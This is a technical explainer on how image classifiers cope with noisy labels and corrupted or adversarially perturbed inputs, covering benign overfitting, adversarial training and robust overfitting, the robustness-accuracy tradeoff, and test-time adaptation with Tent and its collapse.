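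Part of that reversal follows from the scoring, since a prediction can match the wrong label or the corrected one but not both. A ResNet-50 had also proposed the corrected labels, which may favour similar networks. The ranking hardly changed on the whole test set, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of such pictures rose from 2.9 to about 9 percent, an error rate that is not unusual for unchecked data.

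### When an exact fit does no harm

A model that reproduces every wrong label has overfitted by any ordinary standard, but it may still predict new data well. This is called benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when it happens in a linear model with more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data exactly. The theory concerns the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

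The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs in different directions, from largest to smallest, and define two measures of how many small directions remain after the first k:

rₖ = Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ﹥ₖ λᵢ²

If the remaining variances are all equal, both simply count the directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. When k* is small compared with n, the extra error due to noise of variance σ² in the labels is, up to a constant factor,

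σ² (k*/n + n/R), with R taken at k*.

For example, with 100 training examples, 5 important inputs of variance 1 and 10,000 unimportant inputs of variance 0.001, k* is 5 and R is 10,000, so the bracket is 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06. Fitting the label noise exactly then adds error equal to only about 6 percent of the noise variance. If there were only about as many unimportant inputs as examples, the added error would be as large as the noise variance. A separate condition, that the sum of the variances is not too large compared with n, ensures that the model also learns the true relation.

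The model can use the unimportant inputs to fit the errors in the labels. Suppose one label is too high by 1. The model fits this error by adding a multiple of that example's inputs to the weights. The 10,000 unimportant inputs have a total squared length of about 10, so the multiple is 1/10. In a new example these inputs take unrelated values, so the memorised error changes the prediction by only about 0.01. A hundred such errors with random signs change it by about 0.1, and the square of that is the 0.01 in the formula.

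Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that such details matter when the model minimises a different measure of the weights' size. Benign overfitting can then occur with Gaussian inputs but not with others, or the reverse.

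### Memorised errors and noisy inputs

The example also shows why an exact fit can stop being benign when the inputs are noisy. Each memorised error adds 0.1 to the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖², so a hundred add 10. Input noise adds a penalty of s²‖w‖² to the loss. At s² = 0.1, the noise would barely disturb the important inputs, but the memorised errors would add 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the loss, a hundred times as much as on clean inputs.

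The model does even worse against an attacker. A typical input has length 4, but a change of length 0.32 in the direction of the memorised weights can move the prediction by 1. A random change of the same length would move it by about 0.01. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves more generally that the error under attack can grow without limit even when the true relation is robust.

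For classifiers, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, give a theorem that holds for any model that fits its training labels exactly. In its simplest form, the data fall into k equally likely clusters of radius ρ, each belonging to one class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

(k/η) ln(k/δ),

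then with probability 1 − δ every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. An attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can therefore push every one of them onto a memorised error. With 100 clusters, one wrong label in a hundred and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough. Such a classifier could be right on practically all undisturbed inputs and wrong on all of them under attack.

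The theorem implies less about ordinary noise, because a classifier could be wrong at exactly the mislabelled points and right everywhere else, and random noise would almost never hit those points. Real networks change their output gradually, so a network that memorises a wrong label usually misclassifies some nearby points too. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with some labels flipped. For a range of flip rates, error on new copies stayed near zero while error under attack rose steeply, and most successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training examples. Early in training, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, far fewer attacks succeeded.

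How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of label error. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem but also reports experiments in which human labeling errors reduced robustness less than uniformly random label flips did on the same kind of data.

Noise in the training inputs makes memorising harder, so adding it may help when some labels are wrong. *Feature Noise Boosts DNN Generalization under Label Noise* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea and reports accuracy as good as or better than that of specialised methods for noisy labels. Adversarial training has a similar effect, though it can overfit in its own way. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 percent of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 images, 994 of which had random labels, but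 it still fitted most of the randomly labelled images.

### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest on held-out data from the same source. This is a sensible way to prepare for new conditions if the versions that do best on familiar data also do best on data from those conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that they usually do. Accuracy on the two kinds of data was strongly correlated for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, across network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

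Label noise can reverse the positive correlation between networks' accuracy on data like their training data and their accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks to recognise what satellite images show. They selected the training images so that the region of the world helped to predict the label. In the shifted test images, which came from elsewhere, this was no longer true. With correct labels, the networks that were most accurate on images like the training images were also most accurate on the shifted ones. When the researchers added label noise with a probability of 0.5, the correlation became negative among networks that fitted all the training labels. Among those that did not fit them all, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size, it remained positive but was weaker than with correct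 labels. Experiments with coloured handwritten digits showed the same reversal at high noise levels but not at low ones.

The theory uses a linear classifier that labels an input x by the sign of w·x. Some features carry the signal, and the rest are nuisance features, unrelated to the correct label. The shift adds a change δ to the nuisance features only, so the score becomes w·x + w·δ. The score would not change if the model gave the nuisance features no weight, but a model that has memorised wrong labels has to give them some, because the signal cannot account for the errors.

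Suppose that N nuisance features have weights of size between τ and M, that the shift pushes against them with average strength γ and random spread σ, and that no positive score exceeds C before the shift. If Nτγ is larger than C, the probability that the shift turns a positive score negative is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = N(τγ − C/N)² / (2σ²M²).

Suppose all the nuisance weights are 0.1, with γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 200 nuisance features, Γ is 1 and the shift causes an error at least 63 percent of the time. With 400, Γ is 4.5 and the minimum rises to 99 percent.

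More data can make this worse because, if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise, and fitting them takes more nuisance weights. In a simulation with one useful feature out of 300, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on data from the training distribution but lowered it on shifted data.

However, the reversal needs quite special conditions. The satellite experiment used far more label noise than Northcutt and colleagues found in any standard dataset, and the researchers had deliberately added a misleading link between region and label. The shift must also point against the memorised weights. When Sanyal and colleagues turned it further away from that direction in the simulation, the usual positive correlation returned.

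A high validation score is weaker evidence than it looks if the model has fitted nearly all of its training labels and some of them are wrong. Developers can test for this by checking a few hundred training labels by hand and counting how many of the wrong ones the model reproduces. If it reproduces most of them, a small, carefully labelled test set from another place or season is probably a better guide than a large one from the same source. Sanyal and colleagues question the common preference for large noisy datasets over small clean ones. For very large models trained on web data, which kind is better may depend on how often training repeats each example, since a model that sees most examples only once has less opportunity to memorise their errors.

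### Stopping early and leaving out suspicious examples

Early stopping relies on networks learning patterns before errors, but its benefit varies. With the original labels, one of Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet networks reached 72.6 percent test accuracy during training and ended at 67.2. On CIFAR-10 they saw no gain from stopping early. (They picked the best moment using the test photographs themselves, so the ImageNet gain is somewhat optimistic.)

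Small-loss selection also uses this order of learning. After a few passes through the data, the program calculates each example's loss and continues training only on those with a small loss. If the network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the given label, is 0.11 if the picture is labeled "cat" and 2.30 if it is labeled "dog". Zeng and colleagues list several variants, some of which reduce the influence of suspicious examples instead of removing them.

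Discarding high-loss examples and stopping training early both fail when some correctly labelled examples are of a rare kind. In a set of 100 pictures, for example, 20 might have wrong labels and another 5 might show unusual dogs with the right label. Early in training, the network may be equally wrong about all 25. If the program drops the 20 pictures with the highest loss, it will on average remove 16 of the wrong labels and 4 of the 5 unusual dogs. The share of wrong labels among the remaining pictures falls from 20 to 5 percent, which will probably raise the average score, but the network has almost no unusual dogs left to learn from. Early stopping has the same weakness because the network learns a pattern with five examples about as late as it learns the errors.

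In real data, unusual examples can be mistaken for mislabelled ones. The program that Northcutt and colleagues used flagged a correctly labelled picture of an airplane because it showed the runway from inside the cockpit. Averaged over the ten datasets, about half of the labels it flagged turned out not to be errors. *How benign is benign overfitting?* reports the same problem in adversarially trained networks, which fail to fit both mislabelled and unusual training examples and then make mistakes on similar unusual examples in the test set.

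Systematic labeling errors cause the opposite problem. If annotators regularly label one breed of cat as a dog, the network learns this early, so its loss on those pictures is small and the program keeps them.

### Correcting the loss

Loss correction keeps all the examples and allows for the errors in the calculation. It needs a noise matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets the label j. With two classes and 20 percent symmetric flips,

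T = [0.8 0.2; 0.2 0.8].

Take a picture so blurred that, among many pictures like it, 90 percent show cats. The share with the label "cat" is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

An ordinary network with enough data learns to give "cat" a probability of 0.74. With loss correction, the program multiplies the network's probabilities by the matrix T before comparing them with the labels. The network fits the labels best when its own output is 0.9, because multiplying by T turns 0.9 into 0.74. After training, developers leave out T and use the network's output of 0.9.

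In this example the uncorrected network would still predict the right class, because 0.74 is above one half. The correction matters when the probability itself is needed, or when one class is mislabeled more often than the other. If annotators label 40 percent of cats as dogs but never label dogs as cats, a true probability of 0.8 for "cat" appears as 0.48, and the uncorrected network predicts "dog". Dividing 0.48 by 0.6, the share of cats labeled correctly, restores the true probability.

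The same arithmetic applies to test scores. If 20 percent of the test labels are flipped at random, a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 74 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 68 percent. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so developers need more test examples to detect it. If one class is mislabeled more often than the other, the worse model can score higher.

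Loss correction needs an accurate matrix of flip rates. If the true flip rate is 20 percent and developers assume 10, the corrected probability is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.80 instead of 0.90. If they assume 30 percent, the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.10, and the network moves towards complete certainty. The matrix is easiest to estimate with some examples whose labels are known to be correct, but these can be hard to get, for instance for medical images. Even with the correction, a large enough network can memorise every training label, right or wrong, so it also needs early stopping or another safeguard.

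The most serious difficulty is that a single matrix applies the same error rate to every example of a class. Northcutt and colleagues also assume this when they search for errors. But people make more mistakes on difficult pictures. Suppose that annotators flip 5 percent of labels on sharp pictures and 35 percent on blurred ones, and that there are equal numbers of each, so the average is 20 percent. The table shows what the 20 percent matrix does when the true probability of "cat" is 0.9. The last row adds a small group of pictures that annotators mislabel more often than not.

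| Pictures | Flip rate | Share labelled "cat" | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 5% | 0.86 | 1.10, limited to 1 |
| Blurred | 35% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Misleading | 60% | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The corrected model's confidence is too high for sharp pictures and too low for blurred ones, and its predictions for the misleading pictures are wrong. More labels from the same annotators would not help with the misleading pictures, because annotators who mistake most of a set of cats for dogs produce the same labels as annotators who make a few errors on a set of dogs. Developers can only find such a group by having someone more reliable relabel some of the pictures.

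## Training against worst-case noise and the overfitting it causes

In adversarial training, the defence against worst-case noise, the training program looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximization finds, for each training example, the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the loss on these changed examples small. The set Δ of permitted changes usually limits the maximum norm of δ, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, researchers mostly set ε to 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

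Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it by projected gradient descent:

1. It starts from a random change within the bound.
2. It calculates how the loss slopes with respect to each pixel.
3. It moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It cuts back any pixel that has gone beyond the bound.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, typically ten times, and then updates the weights on the resulting picture.

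As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε).

With α = 2 and ε = 8 brightness steps, a pixel that starts 3 steps too bright and has a positive slope goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the program cuts back to 8. It stays there unless the slope changes sign. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the repeated search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search can also miss the worst change, so the robust accuracy that researchers measure this way is only an upper limit, which a stronger attack may lower.

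### Robust overfitting

Developers often train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling or at least not to rise much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing the same in adversarial training substantially raises error on attacked test images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update, to a tenth after 100 passes and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network misclassified 43.2 percent of the test images under attack. By the end it misclassified 51.4 percent, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

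It helps to split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attacker changes them, because they lie too close to the boundary between two classes. It equals the robust error minus the error on unaltered images. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, is based on this decomposition. The table shows all three errors as percentages for four image datasets, all under maximum-norm attacks. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. "Best" is the point in training when robust error was lowest.

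| Images | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end | Boundary error, best | Boundary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 | 25.7 | 35.0 |

On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose by 7 to 8 points, so a developer who watched only clean test error would have seen nothing wrong. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues kept training a published network, and its clean error rose too, with large swings from one pass to the next. That run may have had a more general problem than robust overfitting.

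Changing the learning-rate schedule did not help. With smoother schedules, robust error changed more smoothly but still eventually rose, and its lowest point was higher than with the abrupt cut. Larger networks had lower robust error throughout, but their error still ended above its lowest point. A network twice as wide as the one in the table reached a low of 41.8 percent and ended at 48.8 percent.

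Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when training uses a quick, single-step attack. The network then learns to withstand only that weak attack, and a stronger attack on the training images exposes the problem. Robust overfitting occurs with the same attack in training and testing, so no check on the training images can reveal it.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) later investigated the mechanism by following individual test images from the best point in training to the end. The images that lose their robustness are mostly still classified correctly when they are not attacked. The network has kept the features that identify the object but has also memorised noise in the training images, which the attacker uses to override the correct answer. This fits the table, where boundary error accounts for all the growth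 on the first three collections. It also agrees with the linear example of benign overfitting, where memorised errors hardly affected new inputs until an attacker pushed those inputs in the direction of the errors.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder with a bound of 2/255 than with 8/255, and mentions label noise among the explanations others have proposed. The attack itself could create label noise. If a change of 8 brightness steps makes a blurry horse look like a deer, training still teaches the network to answer "horse", and a larger bound would produce more such examples. Both explanations may be partly right, since a network that memorises noise will memorise these labels too.

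### What early stopping achieved

In 2020 TRADES was the leading method on CIFAR-10, with a reported robust error of 43.4 percent. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3 percent with plain adversarial training, using the same network design and 20-step attack and keeping the weights from the best checkpoint. The TRADES result had also depended on stopping early, and its robust error rose to 50.6 percent when they trained it for longer. Much of the apparent progress in training methods since 2018 therefore came from the choice of when to stop training.

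Using the test images to choose when to stop training understates the error, so they repeated the experiment on a smaller network and chose the stopping point with 1,000 held-out training images. This gave a test error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent at the best stopping point according to the test images. They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the same network, each at its best setting.

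| Remedy | Robust error at the end (%) | Lowest robust error during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Blanking out a random square | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Blending pairs of pictures and their labels | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Adding unlabelled pictures | 47.1 | 40.2 |

When training ran to the end, none of the penalties or alterations beat early stopping. Combining them with early stopping gained at most a few tenths of a point. Strong settings prevented the overfitting only by making the network worse from the start.

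The exception was a semi-supervised method in which an ordinary classifier labels 500,000 unlabelled pictures, and the robust network trains on them along with the original 50,000. The robust error varied widely between passes, by about 4 points around its average of 47.1 percent, but at its lowest it reached 40.2 percent. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the gain must come from the variety of the additional pictures and not from better labels.

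### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more errors on clean images than ordinary networks do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no method can avoid this loss of accuracy, however much data it uses.

In their example, the answer y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Another d weak features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature gives almost no information about y, but the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033. The average has the wrong sign only when chance shifts it at least three standard deviations away from y, so a classifier that uses its sign is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

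An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A change of 0.2 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

No classifier can do well by both measures. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 while the weak ones point to −1. Without an attacker, such conflicts arise when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5 percent of the time, and the right answer is −1. With an attacker, they arise mostly when the strong feature is right, and the right answer is +1. The inputs look exactly the same in both cases. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can afford to follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, since a fifth of 5 percent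 is its whole allowance of errors. Under attack it then follows the strong feature only a fifth of the time, and its accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 percent. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

At 96 percent clean accuracy the limit is 76 percent, and at 95 percent it is 95.

On this account, adversarial training makes a network drop features that are useful but easy to manipulate. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) supports this with synthetic data in which the researchers chose beforehand which features an attacker could manipulate. The adversarially trained network dropped those features and represented fewer features overall.

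Photographs may not resemble the constructed data. People recognise cats and dogs in spite of tiny changes to the pixels, so an accurate and robust classifier for photographs seems to exist. Yang and colleagues argue this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), and blame the training methods for the lost accuracy. Suppose that any cat picture and any dog picture differ by at least 40 brightness steps in some pixel. If no pixel in a cat picture changes by more than 8 steps, the changed picture still differs from every dog picture by at least 32 steps in some pixel. A classifier that gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour would therefore withstand every permitted change to these pictures and make no errors on the unchanged ones. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the same input can belong to either class. Yang and colleagues' argument proves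 that such a classifier exists for the pictures in hand, but not that a network can learn it from 50,000 examples and be right on new ones.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to limited data. A small linear example shows how adding changed copies of training examples can increase error even when their labels are correct. Suppose the true answer equals an input x₁, which has variance 1, and a second input x₂, which has variance 10, is irrelevant. If both inputs are zero in all the training examples, the smallest weights that fit are zero, and the expected squared error is 1. Adding a changed copy in which both inputs are 1, with the correct answer 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to 0.5 and 0.5 and raises the error to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. One more example with x₁ = 1 and x₂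 = 0 would fix the weights at their true values and bring the error to zero.

Experiments with labelled data at first seemed to contradict this. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were few, especially on handwritten digits, because it worked like data augmentation. With more examples, ordinary training did better. But their CIFAR-10 experiments were limited to 50,000 images, and later researchers have trained on thousands of times as many.

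### More data and larger networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks, and under stronger attacks where any are known. The table lists some of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, for a bound of 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Training | Additional pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
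| Ordinary | None | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial, 2018 | None | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| With unlabelled pictures, 2019 | 500,000 real | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| With early stopping, 2020 | None | 85.3 | 53.4 |
| With synthetic pictures, 2021 | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| With synthetic pictures, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| With synthetic pictures, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |

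Since 2018, robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points and clean accuracy by more than 6. The two could not have risen together if the early networks had been at an unavoidable limit, so much of the original loss of accuracy came from limited data and poor methods. The synthetic pictures come from image generators that imitate CIFAR-10. The table does not isolate the effect of data, because the generators improved and the networks grew larger as the number of pictures increased.

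The network in the last row, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still led the leaderboard in April 2026, two years after its publication. Another entry scored 75.3 percent under the standard attacks but 73.1 percent under an attack that researchers adapted to it. Progress has been slower on harder datasets. With 100 classes instead of 10, the leading network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.2 percent and a robust accuracy of 42.7 percent.

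How much clean accuracy robust models still lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the table, but that ordinary network is smaller and far below the best, which reaches 99.5 percent. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the bound was 4/255. These averages include many old models, and Bunzel had to use results from a related design for about half of all the models. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2024. Almost none of these models used additional pictures, and Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, points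 to the strong results of larger networks on ImageNet.

More data and computing power will probably not close the remaining gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, dataset size and data quality. According to these formulas, robust accuracy levels off at about 90 percent, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human accuracy, which the researchers also put at about 90 percent, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

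The human figure comes from a test in which three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, classified them too. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Excluding those images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. The agreement between the two 90 percent figures may be partly luck, because only three people took the test and the attacks were aimed at the network rather than at people.

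Still, the invalid images weaken the argument from distance. Even if every cat in a collection is far from every dog, a small change can make a picture of a cat look like a dog to everybody. A classifier can then match either the original label or what the picture now shows, but not both. The bound of 8/255 is a convention, and when it is applied to pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, the test itself causes part of the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy.

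### From worst-case noise to sensor noise

A camera in the dark does not search for the most harmful change, so it is not obvious that worst-case training helps with its noise. There is, however, a geometric connection. Let an image lie at distance D from a flat boundary between two classes, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so the probability of an error is

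Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise causes an error 1 percent of the time, D must be 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change only a twenty-fourth as long as noise that is nearly always harmless.

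The same formula implies that moving the boundary farther away helps against both. Doubling D reduces an error rate under noise of one in a hundred to about two in a million. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make this connection in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* and argue that researchers should not treat the two kinds of robustness as separate problems. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is only a guide for them.

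Adversarial training hardly helped against corruptions in the AugMix experiments, a less encouraging result than the geometry suggests. One likely reason is the size of the bound. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that adversarial training is a strong defence against common corruptions if developers choose the bound for that purpose. They also found that networks trained with Gaussian noise can overfit to the σ used in training. Worst-case training is less prone to this overfitting, presumably because the changes it searches for have no fixed statistical pattern for the network to learn to recognise.

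Worst-case training can make a network less accurate on some corrupted images, notably those with fog or low contrast. This may be because the network learns to ignore faint edges. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps can erase any edge with a difference of up to 16 steps, by brightening the darker side and darkening the lighter one, so the network learns not to rely on such edges. The attacker can't erase an edge of 40 steps, but fog that cuts contrast to a third reduces it to about 13, and the network then ignores an edge that an ordinary network might still use.

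Large sensor faults are another weak point, as Windmann and colleagues showed with traffic forecasts. A sensor that reports zero for an hour can be wrong by the whole range of the signal, far beyond any noise bound that keeps the training data recognisable.

If a camera is noisy a tenth of the time, even a modest loss on clean pictures takes a large gain on noisy ones to offset. In Bunzel's comparison, worst-case training added an average of 7.6 points to the clean error on CIFAR-10. To offset an increase that large, it would have to remove more than 68 points of error on the noisy pictures, which is rarely possible. With a smaller bound that adds half a point to the clean error, a reduction of 4.5 points on the noisy pictures is enough.

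## Classifiers that adapt themselves to unlabelled data

A classifier that adapts while in use could avoid the fixed compromise of noise training and worst-case training. But nobody labels the pictures it receives, so it has to learn from its own predictions. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that much later work builds on. The method needs only a trained network and the incoming pictures, and it changes less than 1 percent of the network's weights.

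### How Tent works

Tent acts on the normalisation layers that most image networks contain. For each channel, which is the output of one feature detector, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

In the batch normalisation layers for which Wang and colleagues developed the method, μ and σ normally keep their values from training. For each incoming batch of pictures, Tent proceeds as follows:

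1. It discards the training values of μ and σ and calculates new ones from the batch, layer by layer.
2. It classifies the pictures with the new values.
3. It calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all classes, and averages it over the batch.
4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers this average, and leaves all other weights alone.

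The new scales and shifts take effect with the next batch.

The new statistics alone can undo many corruptions. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear days, and fog changes these to 6 and 1. A feature that would measure 12 on a clear day, one standard deviation above the mean, measures 7 in fog. With the old statistics, the layer calculates (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, as if the feature were unusually weak. With the new statistics, it calculates (7 − 6)/1 = 1, the same as on a clear day.

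Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" has an entropy of 0.61 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a certain prediction has zero. Lowering the entropy therefore moves 0.7 towards 0.9. The calculation uses no label, so the update raises the probability of the leading class even if that class is wrong, as "cat" would be if the picture showed a dog.

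The method can still work on average because confident predictions are more often right. All pictures share the same scales and shifts, so updates from many correct predictions can outweigh those from scattered errors, much as correct labels outweigh wrong ones early in training. However, on corrupted photographs in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation (0.22) between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss.

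The gains were nevertheless large. On small photographs in 10 classes with the most severe corruptions, error fell from 40.8 percent without adaptation to 17.3 percent with new statistics and 14.3 percent with Tent. With 100 classes, the figures were 67.2, 42.6 and 37.3 percent. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, error was 49.9 percent with new statistics and 44.0 percent with Tent, compared with 50.2 percent for the best noise training by Rusak and colleagues and 51.7 percent for AugMix. Most of the improvement on the small photographs came from the new statistics, which involve no learning. Tent's entropy step reduced error by a further 3 to 6 percentage points in all three tests.

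Wang and colleagues also reported failures. Tent did not help on a new set of clean photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way as ImageNet, although the network made more errors on them than on the original ImageNet images. A network trained on photographed house numbers adapted well to handwritten digits, with error falling from 18.2 to 10.0 percent. But when a network trained on handwritten digits adapted to house numbers, error rose from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. That network was wrong on most pictures before adapting, so most updates probably reinforced mistakes.

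### How a small bias becomes a collapse

If a model answers "bottle" to every picture with complete certainty, its predictions have zero entropy, which is the best possible value when the aim is to minimise entropy. Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction could lead to this problem, and expected to avoid it by optimising a whole batch with shared parameters. But changing a shared parameter can also raise the probability of "bottle" for every picture at once.

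A small calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and let z be the log-odds that the network gives to "cat". The negative gradient of the loss with respect to z is z·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "cat". Now suppose that a corruption adds a bias of 0.2 to z for every picture, and that the update changes only this bias.

| Typical confidence without the bias | z for cats | z for dogs | Push from cats | Push from dogs | Effect on the bias |
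|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.2 | −0.8 | +0.21 | −0.17 | Grows |
| 95% | 3.2 | −2.8 | +0.12 | −0.15 | Shrinks |

Lowering the entropy corrects a small bias when the network's confidence is above about 82 percent. Below that threshold, the bias grows until the network classifies every input as a cat. The 82 percent figure does not apply to real networks, because they have many classes and also change their scales, but the example suggests why the same method can succeed under mild noise and fail under strong noise.

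In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on photographs with Gaussian noise. The network adapted well at the third of five severity levels, but at the fifth it came to put nearly all pictures in one class. During that collapse, the gradients grew sharply and then fell almost to zero, because the loss that Tent minimises is nearly flat once the network is certain of every prediction. Further adaptation therefore cannot bring the network back.

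Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, use "collapse" more broadly, for any adapting model whose accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation. They found that the size of the adapted weights keeps increasing under entropy minimisation but explodes only after accuracy has collapsed, so it is of little use as a warning.

### Streams of data that cause trouble

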